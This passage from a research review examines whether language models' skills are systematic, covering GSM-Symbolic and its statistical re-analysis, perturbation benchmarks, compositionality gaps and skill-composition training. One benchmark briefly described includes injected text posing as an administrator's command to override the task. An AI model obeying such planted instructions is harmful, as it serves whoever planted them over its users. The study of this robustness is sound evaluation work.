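If a model can define a concept but not use it, either the model interprets the concept in a way no person would, or a correct definition was never enough to show understanding, even in people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favors the second explanation, since students often memorize definitions to pass exams. Its author also objects that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues present selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the same tasks to people. Testing people who had just defined the concepts correctly would be the obvious way to decide between the two explanations. The post's author expects that people would fail less often than the models, which the post says fail 20% to 30% of the time. The 20% figure is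 wrong because the post halves the failure rates for generation and editing to undo a doubling that the researchers never applied to those tasks.

All seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The rates are therefore not estimates for current models.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which varied how hard it was to apply the same piece of knowledge. The researchers started from Korean exam questions that at least two of three Korean models had answered wrongly, and listed the facts and rules each question required. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then wrote new questions from these. Some required judging whether a case met a rule's conditions, and others required choosing between two rules that both seemed to apply. Misapplied knowledge accounted for 37.3% of the three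 models' errors on the original questions and 76.9% on the new ones. When the researchers gave eight models the required knowledge along with the questions, errors of this kind persisted. The study cannot show how common such errors are, because it kept only new questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared what two small models said about strategy in a simulated market with what they did. In 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini turned its knowledge into the correct action once. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition its statements and its actions were each correct in 25.9% of cases. Comparing only these two averages would miss the remaining gap between words and action, because the study's figures imply that the correct statements and correct actions only partly overlapped. In 14.8% of cases, the model was right in words but wrong in action.

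Even at defining terms, models may be less reliable than a list of their correct definitions suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but could not reliably judge definitions of it and rejected some correct ones.

Comparing which questions are hard for people and for models gives a rough idea of how far F_l and F_h overlap. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that when models take tests written for people, the order of difficulty can match much of the human order, but how closely it matches varies widely between subjects and tests. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to predict which questions students would find hard. Larger models were not reliably better at this and tended to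 agree with one another more than with the students' results. An exam may therefore work nearly as well on models as on people in one subject and much worse in another.

### What people infer from one answer

People who try out a model make the same kind of inference as an examiner, usually from fewer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's estimate of the chance that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered question x′.

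To measure the function, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers focused on pairs likely to produce a change.

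The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether people would change their estimate. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT ranked the first as more likely to do so 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. These reactions make sense when judging a person but can mislead when judging a model. After people saw Llama-2 70B correctly track which soccer players had swapped positions, they raised their estimate for an almost identical problem, which the model then got wrong.

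A more capable model can perform worse in deployment, because people decide what to use it for based on what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do any mathematics, since people who know multivariable calculus nearly always know single-variable calculus too.

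Suppose the user has 100 questions of each type. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the second model all 300, and it answers 200 correctly, so accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. This fall could not happen if both models faced the same mix of questions, however the tester reweighted it. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, the first model is worth 100 and the second is worth 200 − 100c. The second is better if c is less than 1 and worse if it is more than 1.

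Vafa and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared eight real models. They scored how well people's estimates, as predicted by BERT, matched each model's answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst, at 0.466. For a user who requires 99% confidence because mistakes are very harmful, GPT-4 had the worst score and Alpaca the best.

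The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca 0.392, and at 90% GPT-4 was still ahead. More importantly, the score at the 99% threshold gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one and then divides by the total weight, so it comes close to measuring how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. Getting fewer questions wrong barely raises it. GPT-4's low score therefore means that people were slightly less suspicious of its mistakes than of Alpaca's, and a cautious user might still have been much better off with GPT-4. The survey also showed people only one answer at a time, and people may since have learned to expect odd gaps in what models can do.

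### Uneven skill in doctors

Human skill is less uniform than the haiku example suggests. In the 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University observed doctors and students diagnosing simulated patients, hoping to find the general reasoning skill that made someone an expert. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published the Michigan State findings in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), experts and novices reasoned in much the same way. Both thought of a few diagnoses early and then tested them, but the experts thought of better ones. Performance on one case poorly predicted performance on another, with correlations between cases of about 0.1 to 0.3.

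Elstein called this content specificity, and many researchers now call it case specificity. Gruppen's *Clinical Reasoning* (2016) describes it as the field's most reproducible result and reports little consistency even between cases with the same diagnosis. It also appears within a single specialty, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020).

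A resemblance can also mislead doctors, much as the altered riddles misled the models. In an experiment that Norman describes, residents learned to read electrocardiograms from a series of examples. Some saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and others saw it in an 80-year-old woman. All of them later saw a 55-year-old banker with a different heart problem. A patient's job is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but residents who had seen the banker with a heart attack diagnosed the new patient correctly 23% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

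Low correlations between cases do not by themselves prove that skill is specific to cases. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the phenomenon is partly an artifact of imprecise measurement. If each doctor has the same chance of success on every case, and this chance averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points between doctors, the correlation between passing one case and passing another is 0.1²/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.05, even though nobody's skill depends on the case. The doctors differ so little in general skill that luck accounts for most of the differences in their results on a single case. Likewise, a low correlation between two test items does not by itself show that models' competence is unsystematic.

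Cases may also be the wrong unit for measuring competence. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analyzed three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. About 80% of the error variance, the variation that makes scores unreliable, came from differences in how a student did on questions about the same case, rather than from differences between cases.

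### Sampling many cases

Norman advises medical examiners to score the outcomes of many short cases instead of scrutinizing how a student reasons through one or two. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how many cases are needed. If the correlation between cases is r, an exam with n cases has a reliability, meaning its expected correlation with another exam of the same kind, of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 10 cases if r is 0.3, 16 if it is 0.2, and 36 if it is 0.1. Real exams often fall short of 0.8. The Canadian exams had an estimated reliability of 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the number of questions per case, and would have had to be about three times as long to reach 0.8.

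This remedy is in one respect easier to apply to models, because a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. If the questions come from the work the model will do, the hold-out guarantee covers its average performance on that work, without keystone sets or the assumption that F_l = F_h.

It is hard to know what to sample when testing a general-purpose model. Medical examiners can list the conditions a new doctor should recognize, but there is no comparable list of tasks for such a model. Norman attributes most of the unevenness in doctors to what they know, so covering more topics should reveal more of their gaps. For models, topics can be a poor guide to where the gaps are. The riddles and their altered copies required the same knowledge, as did the old and new questions in Kim and colleagues' study. A tester could sample hundreds of topics and still miss a failure that depends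 on how a question is phrased. The Canadian results suggest that topics are an imperfect guide for doctors too, so the difference is one of degree.

A large sample also does not identify the individual failures. To deal with this, medicine supplements exams with years of supervised practice before new doctors treat patients independently. A firm that wants similar assurance about a model would have to check the model's work on real tasks for some time before relying on it, and decide how much of that checking to repeat when a new version replaces it.

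## Experiments that alter test items

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on how a question is phrased by changing the question's names, numbers or wording, or by adding an irrelevant detail, while keeping the required reasoning the same. They then compare the model's accuracy on the original and altered versions. (Fascendini and colleagues' riddle copies were a different kind of test, because removing the trick changed the required reasoning.) The table shows these changes to one school-level math problem.

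| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| Names | Mei picks 44 plums on Monday, 58 on Tuesday, and twice Monday's number on Wednesday. How many does she have? | 190 |
| Numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 45 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 138 |
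| Wording | How large is Oliver's three-day kiwi harvest if Friday brought 44, Saturday 58, and Sunday double Friday's total? | 190 |
| Irrelevant detail | As in the first row, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. | 190 |

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gave a similar problem to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model answered 185 because it subtracted the five small kiwis.

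### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether high scores on GSM8K reflected an ability to reason. They turned 100 of its questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and added conditions that kept the answers sensible. They generated 50 questions from each template, 5,000 in total, and tested 25 models.

Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium fell from 89% on the 100 originals to 82.5%, and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, fell from 80% to 74%. The strongest models' scores changed less. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, and o1-mini improved slightly. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

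Longer questions caused larger drops in accuracy. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses to each question, such as a discount on phone bills above $10, Phi-3-medium fell further to 53.1% and GPT-4o to 88%. But these questions take more steps to solve, so people would probably do worse on them too.

Adding a statement that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer had the most striking effect. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these questions, and Phi-3-mini fell from 85% on the original questions to 18%. Even o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, fell from 96% to 77.4%. First showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement made little difference for some, though a few weaker models improved a lot.

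Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' mathematical reasoning was fragile. They hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

Some of the irrelevant statements might mislead people too. In one question, a customer buys ten loaves of sourdough and ten muffins, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. When asked how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, o1-preview left out the donated items. Someone who assumes that every detail in a math problem matters might do the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with what they would expect of a grade-school student but did not report testing any students.

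### The 2026 re-analysis

The drops caused by new names and numbers are open to a statistical objection. Each question had 50 new versions but only one original, so luck affects the score on the originals much more. For example, Google's Gemma2-27b fell from 92% on the originals to an average of 88.3% on the new versions. Its scores on the 50 sets of new versions had a standard deviation of 2.56 points, so their average has a standard error of 2.56/√50, or 0.36 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues' test treats the original score as exact, which makes the drop of 3.7 points about ten standard errors. But a score of 92% on 100 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points. Including it reduces the drop to about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

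Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this objection in 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the objection's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that if a model truly understood a question, changing the names in it would never change the outcome, so luck would play almost no part in the model's score.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models, all of which have openly available weights. They analyzed the results with a mixed model, which allows for some questions being harder than others:

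log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for an original) + u

Here each question has its own term u, which measures how easy it is, and b is the effect of moving from the original version to a new one. To estimate the uncertainty in b, they refitted the equation to 2,000 random resamples of the questions.

Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average score fell by 5.3 points. But the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level for only eight models. With 20 tests at that level, about one would be significant by chance even if the new versions made no difference. After a standard correction for this, the only significant drop was for phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose score fell from 60% to 39.7%.

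The other drops may still be real, because 100 originals are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points in a single model. But the nineteen drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do worse on the new ones.

The original questions were easier in at least one way, because they had smaller numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 40 and 50 scores 3.3, and one containing 400 and 500 scores 5.3. Once they included this measure in the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

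Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. They found that Gemma2-9b got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But small differences add up over several steps, so if a question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. This 2.3-point fall is a large part of the 3.4-point drop that Długosz and colleagues measured for this model.

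The drop also depended on the format of the prompt. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats on the eight models. Two included solutions in ordinary language, and two required a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five models, the drop was not significant under any of the four. For phi-2, it remained under both ordinary-language formats but disappeared under both program formats, which suggests that the model had more trouble with arithmetic than with working out what to calculate.

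The prompt format can also hide the effect of altering test items. With one of the ordinary-language prompts, Llama-3-8B's score on the original items fell from 55% to 21%, partly because the model often gave no answer. A model that fails most of the original items has little room to do worse on the new versions.

The repetition also casts doubt on some of the figures from 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7b's score fell from 50% to 25.6% when names and numbers were changed, the largest drop of any model. Długosz and colleagues found scores of 48% and 47.7% for the same model. In the 2024 table, several pairs of models that differ only in their final training have identical scores on the new versions, which suggests copying errors.

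Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's four models because testing them would have cost too much, and one Microsoft model because they could not get it to run. They also did not examine the longer questions or the irrelevant statements. Their criticism therefore applies to the smaller drops in the 2024 study but not to the large ones from irrelevant statements.

### Graded changes to the same questions

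*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses the same 100 originals to test how large a change models can withstand. A language model wrote altered versions at five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 tests. Six of the seven kinds of change preserve the correct answer, while the seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should point out the problem.

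The table shows results for four models. The figures for altered questions are weighted averages in which larger changes count for more.

| Questions | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrased | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| With typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| With irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
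| With conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The two strongest models were almost unaffected by paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences. These results look much better than those from 2024, though some of the improvement may come from easier distractions. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote irrelevant statements that looked relevant, whereas Golsefid used a language model to confirm that the added sentences were irrelevant.

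All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions. Each fell below 80% of its score on the original items at some level of severity. At the highest level, the added text posed as an administrator's command to override the task. This matters for deployment because a model may come across such text in an email or on a web page. But a model that follows a false instruction may still be able to do the math.

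Questions with an impossible premise, such as someone eating seven of their five apples, were harder still. Three of the models recognized the problem only 7% to 8% of the time, and usually carried out the arithmetic anyway. Phi-4 mini, which did worst on the original questions, recognized it 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have made the models less likely to point out the problem. That cannot fully explain the failures, because the same models responded correctly to more than nine in ten questions that lacked essential information.

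### Newer models and harder problems

Newer models have little trouble with new names and numbers. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic. It scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the new versions. It got only the original right in 18 pairs and only the new version right in 5. Having the model write code did not help. It then got only the original right in 25 to 31 pairs, depending on the method.

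Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, found similar stability on harder problems. They rewrote each of 130 high-school competition problems four times, changing the story and variable names but keeping the numbers. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 96.1% to 96.4%. Some smaller models' scores dropped much more, one of them by 11.5 points.

Even a careful rewrite can accidentally change a problem, as one of Kirtane and colleagues' published examples shows. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and both earn the same amount per dog. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same whether Denali took on 4x more dogs or x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This gives (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x is 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions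 to his signed copies would be the same whether she acquired 4y more first editions or he gave her y of his signed copies.

The recorded answer is still 5. But taken literally, the new wording means that a gift of signed copies does not give Alice any more first editions, so the equation becomes (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), which gives y = 8. A model that read the new version carefully could lose a point for answering 8.

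*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) made larger changes to the stories in GSM8K questions while keeping the final answers the same. It tested twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, plain paraphrases lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and new stories lowered it by 4.0. Applying new stories to questions from GSM-Symbolic, which already had changed names and numbers, lowered it by 8.3.

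These drops partly reflect how Singh and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded many of the rewrites that three other models all solved, which left a harder set. Some rewrites also need an extra step. In one question, a shopper with $1,100 ends up with $11 in change, while in another version the shopper ends up with 1% of the money, so the model has to calculate the $11 first.

For olympiad problems, the published evidence consists mainly of examples. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict, from a model's internal workings, whether it will still solve a problem correctly after the problem is changed. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time, but only 60% of the time after a rewording. On another problem, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. Štefánik and colleagues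 chose these examples to show that changes can mislead strong models, so they are not typical results. Both models are older than today's leading ones.

The competition's scoring rule could make models look more fragile than they are. According to *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), the organizers consider only problems that a model solves every time. They label its success "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 points under any of seven kinds of change. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each version of a problem on any attempt, and it solves the original ten times out of ten. If it then gets ten attempts at each kind of change, there is about a 40% chance that it will solve seven or fewer in at least one of the seven sets. Its success would then be labeled "spurious" even though the changes made no difference to its ability. More attempts would reduce this risk.

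### What a drop or its absence shows

A reliable drop in score shows that a model is sensitive to some difference between the original and altered questions. Before concluding that the model's skill is item-specific, a tester must rule out other explanations. Larger numbers, extra steps, an unfamiliar format or a faulty rewrite can lower a score even if the model's skill is systematic. Some of these are hard to avoid. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers is a good test for memorization, but also changes the mathematical problem.

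Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is another explanation. A model that has memorized the originals will do better on them than on new versions, even if it solves unfamiliar problems systematically. Its score on the originals is then too high, but its score on the new versions may reflect its ability well. Singh and colleagues found signs of memorization in models that sometimes gave the recorded answer to faulty rewrites whose numbers no longer led to it.

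They also found that rewriting questions lowered accuracy by about 5% on a benchmark from 2022, but had a negligible effect on a 2024 benchmark and no effect on one from late 2025. This would be expected if models had memorized more of the older questions, but the three benchmarks also test different skills, which could explain the pattern too.

Comparing the new versions with one another can help separate contamination from unsystematic competence. GSM-Symbolic has 50 sets, each containing one new version of every question. A model that had memorized the originals but was otherwise perfectly systematic would solve either all 50 new versions of a question or none, so it would score the same on every set. If success on each version were instead independent and random, Gemma2-27b's average of 88.3% would imply a standard deviation of 3.2 points between sets, compared with the actual 2.56.

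Nearly two-thirds of the variation in the model's results was between versions of the same question (the square of 2.56/3.2 is 0.64). Memorizing the originals cannot explain that, but larger numbers in some versions might, and so might slips. To tell slips from gaps in skill, a tester could run each version many times with some randomness in the model's answers. Errors caused by slips would appear in different versions from run to run, while those caused by gaps would recur in the same versions.

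Memorization can survive rewording, as *LeakScale* found with coding tasks, so it is still possible when accuracy does not drop. *Reveree* (2026) tested models on security exercises in which the solver analyzes a program to find a hidden string. In one collection, models could recall the hidden strings from the exercise descriptions alone. Renaming and paraphrasing those exercises changed the success rate by no more than five points, so a tester relying on that check might have missed the memorization.

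GPT-5's steady results on rewritten competition problems are still good evidence that its success on them does not depend on particular names or stories. But each rewrite calls for the same steps in the same order as the original. On Hadley's scale, replacing Oliver with Mei tests only weak systematicity, because it puts a familiar word in a familiar position. A model could solve every version of the kiwi problem, and every version of a phone-bill problem in which the price per minute falls after ten minutes. It might still fail a problem that combines the two, in which Oliver sells his kiwis at a price that falls after the first ten.

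## Experiments that recombine mastered skills

To find out whether a model can combine two skills, a tester has to measure each skill separately and then both together. Without the separate scores, a failure on the combined task could simply mean that the model lacks one of the skills.

### The compositionality gap

Suppose a tester asks a model who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and the model correctly answers John Boyne. In a separate query, it correctly gives Boyne's birth year as 1971. The tester then asks when the writer of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. A model that can combine the two facts will answer 1971.

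The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong, out of those where it answers each step correctly on its own. If a model gets both steps right for 50 books but the combined question right for only 30 of them, the gap is 20/50, or 40%.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. One was the task of giving an author's birth year. The others were to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, to add 100 to a number and double the result, and to name the capital of the country where a park lies. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% to 49%. Added size helped less as the models grew, and Llama 3's gap did not narrow between the model with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned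 version with 405 billion.

Reasoning narrowed the gap much more for OpenAI's models than for DeepSeek's. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

The other models had to answer immediately, without first writing down the author's name, so their gaps probably overstate how often they would fail in a deployment that lets them work step by step. In the main test, the prompt also contained ten examples but no instructions, so a model could have misread the task, for instance by giving the year a book was published.

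Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a small Llama 3 model using logit lens, a method that translates the model's internal state at each layer into the words it most strongly indicates. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", the Spanish for "authentic", the English word "authentic" tended to appear first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name left no detectable trace, even when the year was correct. Across tasks, such traces were only weakly related to accuracy. A correct answer to a question that combines two skills is therefore poor evidence that the model combined those skills to reach it.

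The direct route may still use a general rule rather than a lookup table. The model used this route most on tasks where applying a single shift to its internal representation of each input gives a result close to the answer, and such a shift is a rule that covers many items.

### Newly taught words

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested spatial reasoning with short stories about points on a grid. For example, if B is above A and C is to the right of B, then C is to the upper right of A. The number of steps is the number of sentences the model has to chain together.

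In one experiment, the researchers replaced the direction words with nonsense words. To teach the new words, they included five example stories in the prompt, each written first with the nonsense words and then in English, but they did not translate any word individually. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, new words | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, new words |
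|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 52% | 26% |

There are eight possible answers, so GPT-4o was close to guessing on new-word stories of two or more steps.

Much of the drop in accuracy appeared on one-step stories, which contain a single relation and so require no chaining. GPT-4o fell from 99% to 37% on these, which suggests that it often failed to learn what the new words meant. The new words lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 48 points on one-step stories, and adding a second step lowered it by only 13 more. Unfamiliar words were not a problem in themselves, since giving the points nonsense names made little difference to either model's accuracy. A model can copy a new name without understanding it, but it has to work out the meaning of a new direction word.

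The English results are better evidence about combining skills. If GPT-4o read each sentence correctly 99% of the time and combined them flawlessly, it would score about 90% on ten-step stories, not the 21% it actually scored. However, longer stories also required the model to sort shuffled sentences and add up the moves, which one-step stories do not test.

McPheat and colleagues separated reading from combining. They asked models only to translate each story into a formal language, then gave the translation to a logic program. With the logic program, GPT-4o's accuracy on ten-step stories was about 90%. A firm that tested GPT-4o alone would have badly underestimated how well it could do with such a program. But the translations became unreliable in very long stories, and accuracy at 100 steps was about 20%.

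Without the logic program, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro maintained their accuracy for the most steps, but it dropped sharply at 50 steps and approached chance level at 100. The researchers reported the new-word test only for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

### Lake and Baroni's network

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a small network matched or exceeded people at systematic generalization. The dispute over whether networks can meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge has recently centered on that network.

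The network is a transformer, the same general design that underlies chatbots, but Lake and Baroni trained it only on tiny artificial languages. These use eight made-up words and six colors of disc. Some words stand for a colored disc, and others are instructions, such as repeating a disc three times. In each of the 100,000 training episodes, the network received examples from one language and had to translate more strings. In the main test, one color word appeared only by itself in the examples, and the network had to combine it with the instructions.

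Goodale and Mascarenhas tried other strings in the language that Lake and Baroni had used for this test. With its made-up words put into English, its three instructions are:

- "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red.
- "Blue thrice" means three blue discs.
- "X after Y" means the discs for Y followed by the discs for X.

"Red surround blue after blue thrice" should therefore give three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried this string with every pairing of words and colors, and the network was right 46% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 70% if another possible reading of the string also counts as correct, and to 86% if the order of the examples is shuffled as well.

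The network had handled "blue surround blue after blue thrice" in the same languages. This contrast slightly exaggerates the inconsistency, because the correct answer is six blue discs, so a network that put them in the wrong order would still be right. The effect of color is harder to discount. With the examples in their original order, accuracy on the first string was 62% when the held-out color was green and 16% when it was yellow, although nothing in the task distinguishes the two colors.

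Of 100 randomly generated strings, the network got 51 right with every pairing, 24 with only some, and 25 with none. It could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, as in its training, but not once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times. They expect people would find this easy, but did not test this.

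Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, tested a different version of the network. They found that 179 of the 200 test episodes used a set of instructions that had also appeared together in training, apart from the choice of words and colors. The network could therefore have done well on most of the test without handling any new set of instructions. In the worst episode it answered only 41% of the queries correctly, partly because it confused "twice" with "thrice".

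This network is a small, special-purpose system that cannot process words outside its fixed vocabulary, so its successes and failures are little evidence about large language models. But it shows how a few well-chosen test strings can make a patchy skill look systematic.

Cao and Wang (2026) tested another small model more thoroughly in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*. They trained Google's T5-small to turn sentences into logical formulas. The training data included passives and relative clauses, but never both in one sentence. The model got every held-out sentence right, including those that combined the two. Cao and Wang also found internal signals for who did what to whom, and altering these signals affected the output more than comparable control changes did. This is the kind of evidence about representations that Vegner and colleagues wanted, though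 the sentences came from fixed templates.

### Skills trained as add-ons

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports average accuracies of at most 7.6% on combinations of skills that worked well alone. Each skill was a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors that the researchers inserted before the input, rather than one of the model's own skills. The model's parameters stayed fixed.

For example, one block shifts the digits of a number to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighboring digits, turning that result into 66747328. When the researchers put both blocks into one query, the models nearly always failed. When they used one query per block and passed the first answer to the second query, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

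The evidence suggests that the failures come from the blocks rather than from a general inability to combine operations. The new blocks usually worked with operations that the model had learned in its own training and that had also appeared in the blocks' training. In another test on two models, blocks used with the partner blocks they had trained alongside reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. Replacing those partners with separately trained blocks for the same operations cut accuracy to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement worked well alone.

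Written instructions also did better than learned blocks in a comparison on the largest model, which used 18 pairs of skills that edited different parts of a record. The instructions worked about as well in one query as in two for 16 pairs, while the blocks interfered with each other in all 18. The low scores should worry a developer who plans to attach separately trained pieces to a model, but they do not measure how well a model combines abilities from its ordinary training.

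*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 open models, most of them now old, could combine simple tasks taught through examples in the prompt. Each task, such as replacing words with their opposites or swapping two words, had its own symbol. With both of these symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". More examples of the combined task helped the models. More examples of the separate tasks usually lowered accuracy on the combination, because the models became more likely to perform only one of the two. A tester who adds examples of the separate tasks to help a model may therefore make it look less capable.

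### Training that produces composition

Several studies have trained models to succeed on skill combinations they had not practiced. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One function appends the reversed string, turning "nar" into "narran", and another removes the vowels, turning "narran" into "nrrn". The model first learned each function separately under a meaningless name. The researchers then had it practice on functions from one group and tested it on combinations of functions from another.

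| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to about 15%, and it changed the kind of mistakes the model made. On problems with three functions, the other versions mostly failed by ignoring part of the problem or misreading how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the most common error was to get the structure right but one function wrong.

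These scores are still low for a model that can combine functions reliably. A model that got each function right 90% of the time and combined them perfectly would score 73% on three functions. Some of the shortfall may be because many of the functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

The model's skill at combining also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Accuracy on problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, even though the reinforcement learning used only strings. On problems with four numbers, accuracy reached only about 6%. A version of the model that had not first learned the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

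Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The models succeeded on larger problems and on tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. A model that solves some trees of a given depth may therefore fail on others of the same depth.

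The effect also appears with ordinary math problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

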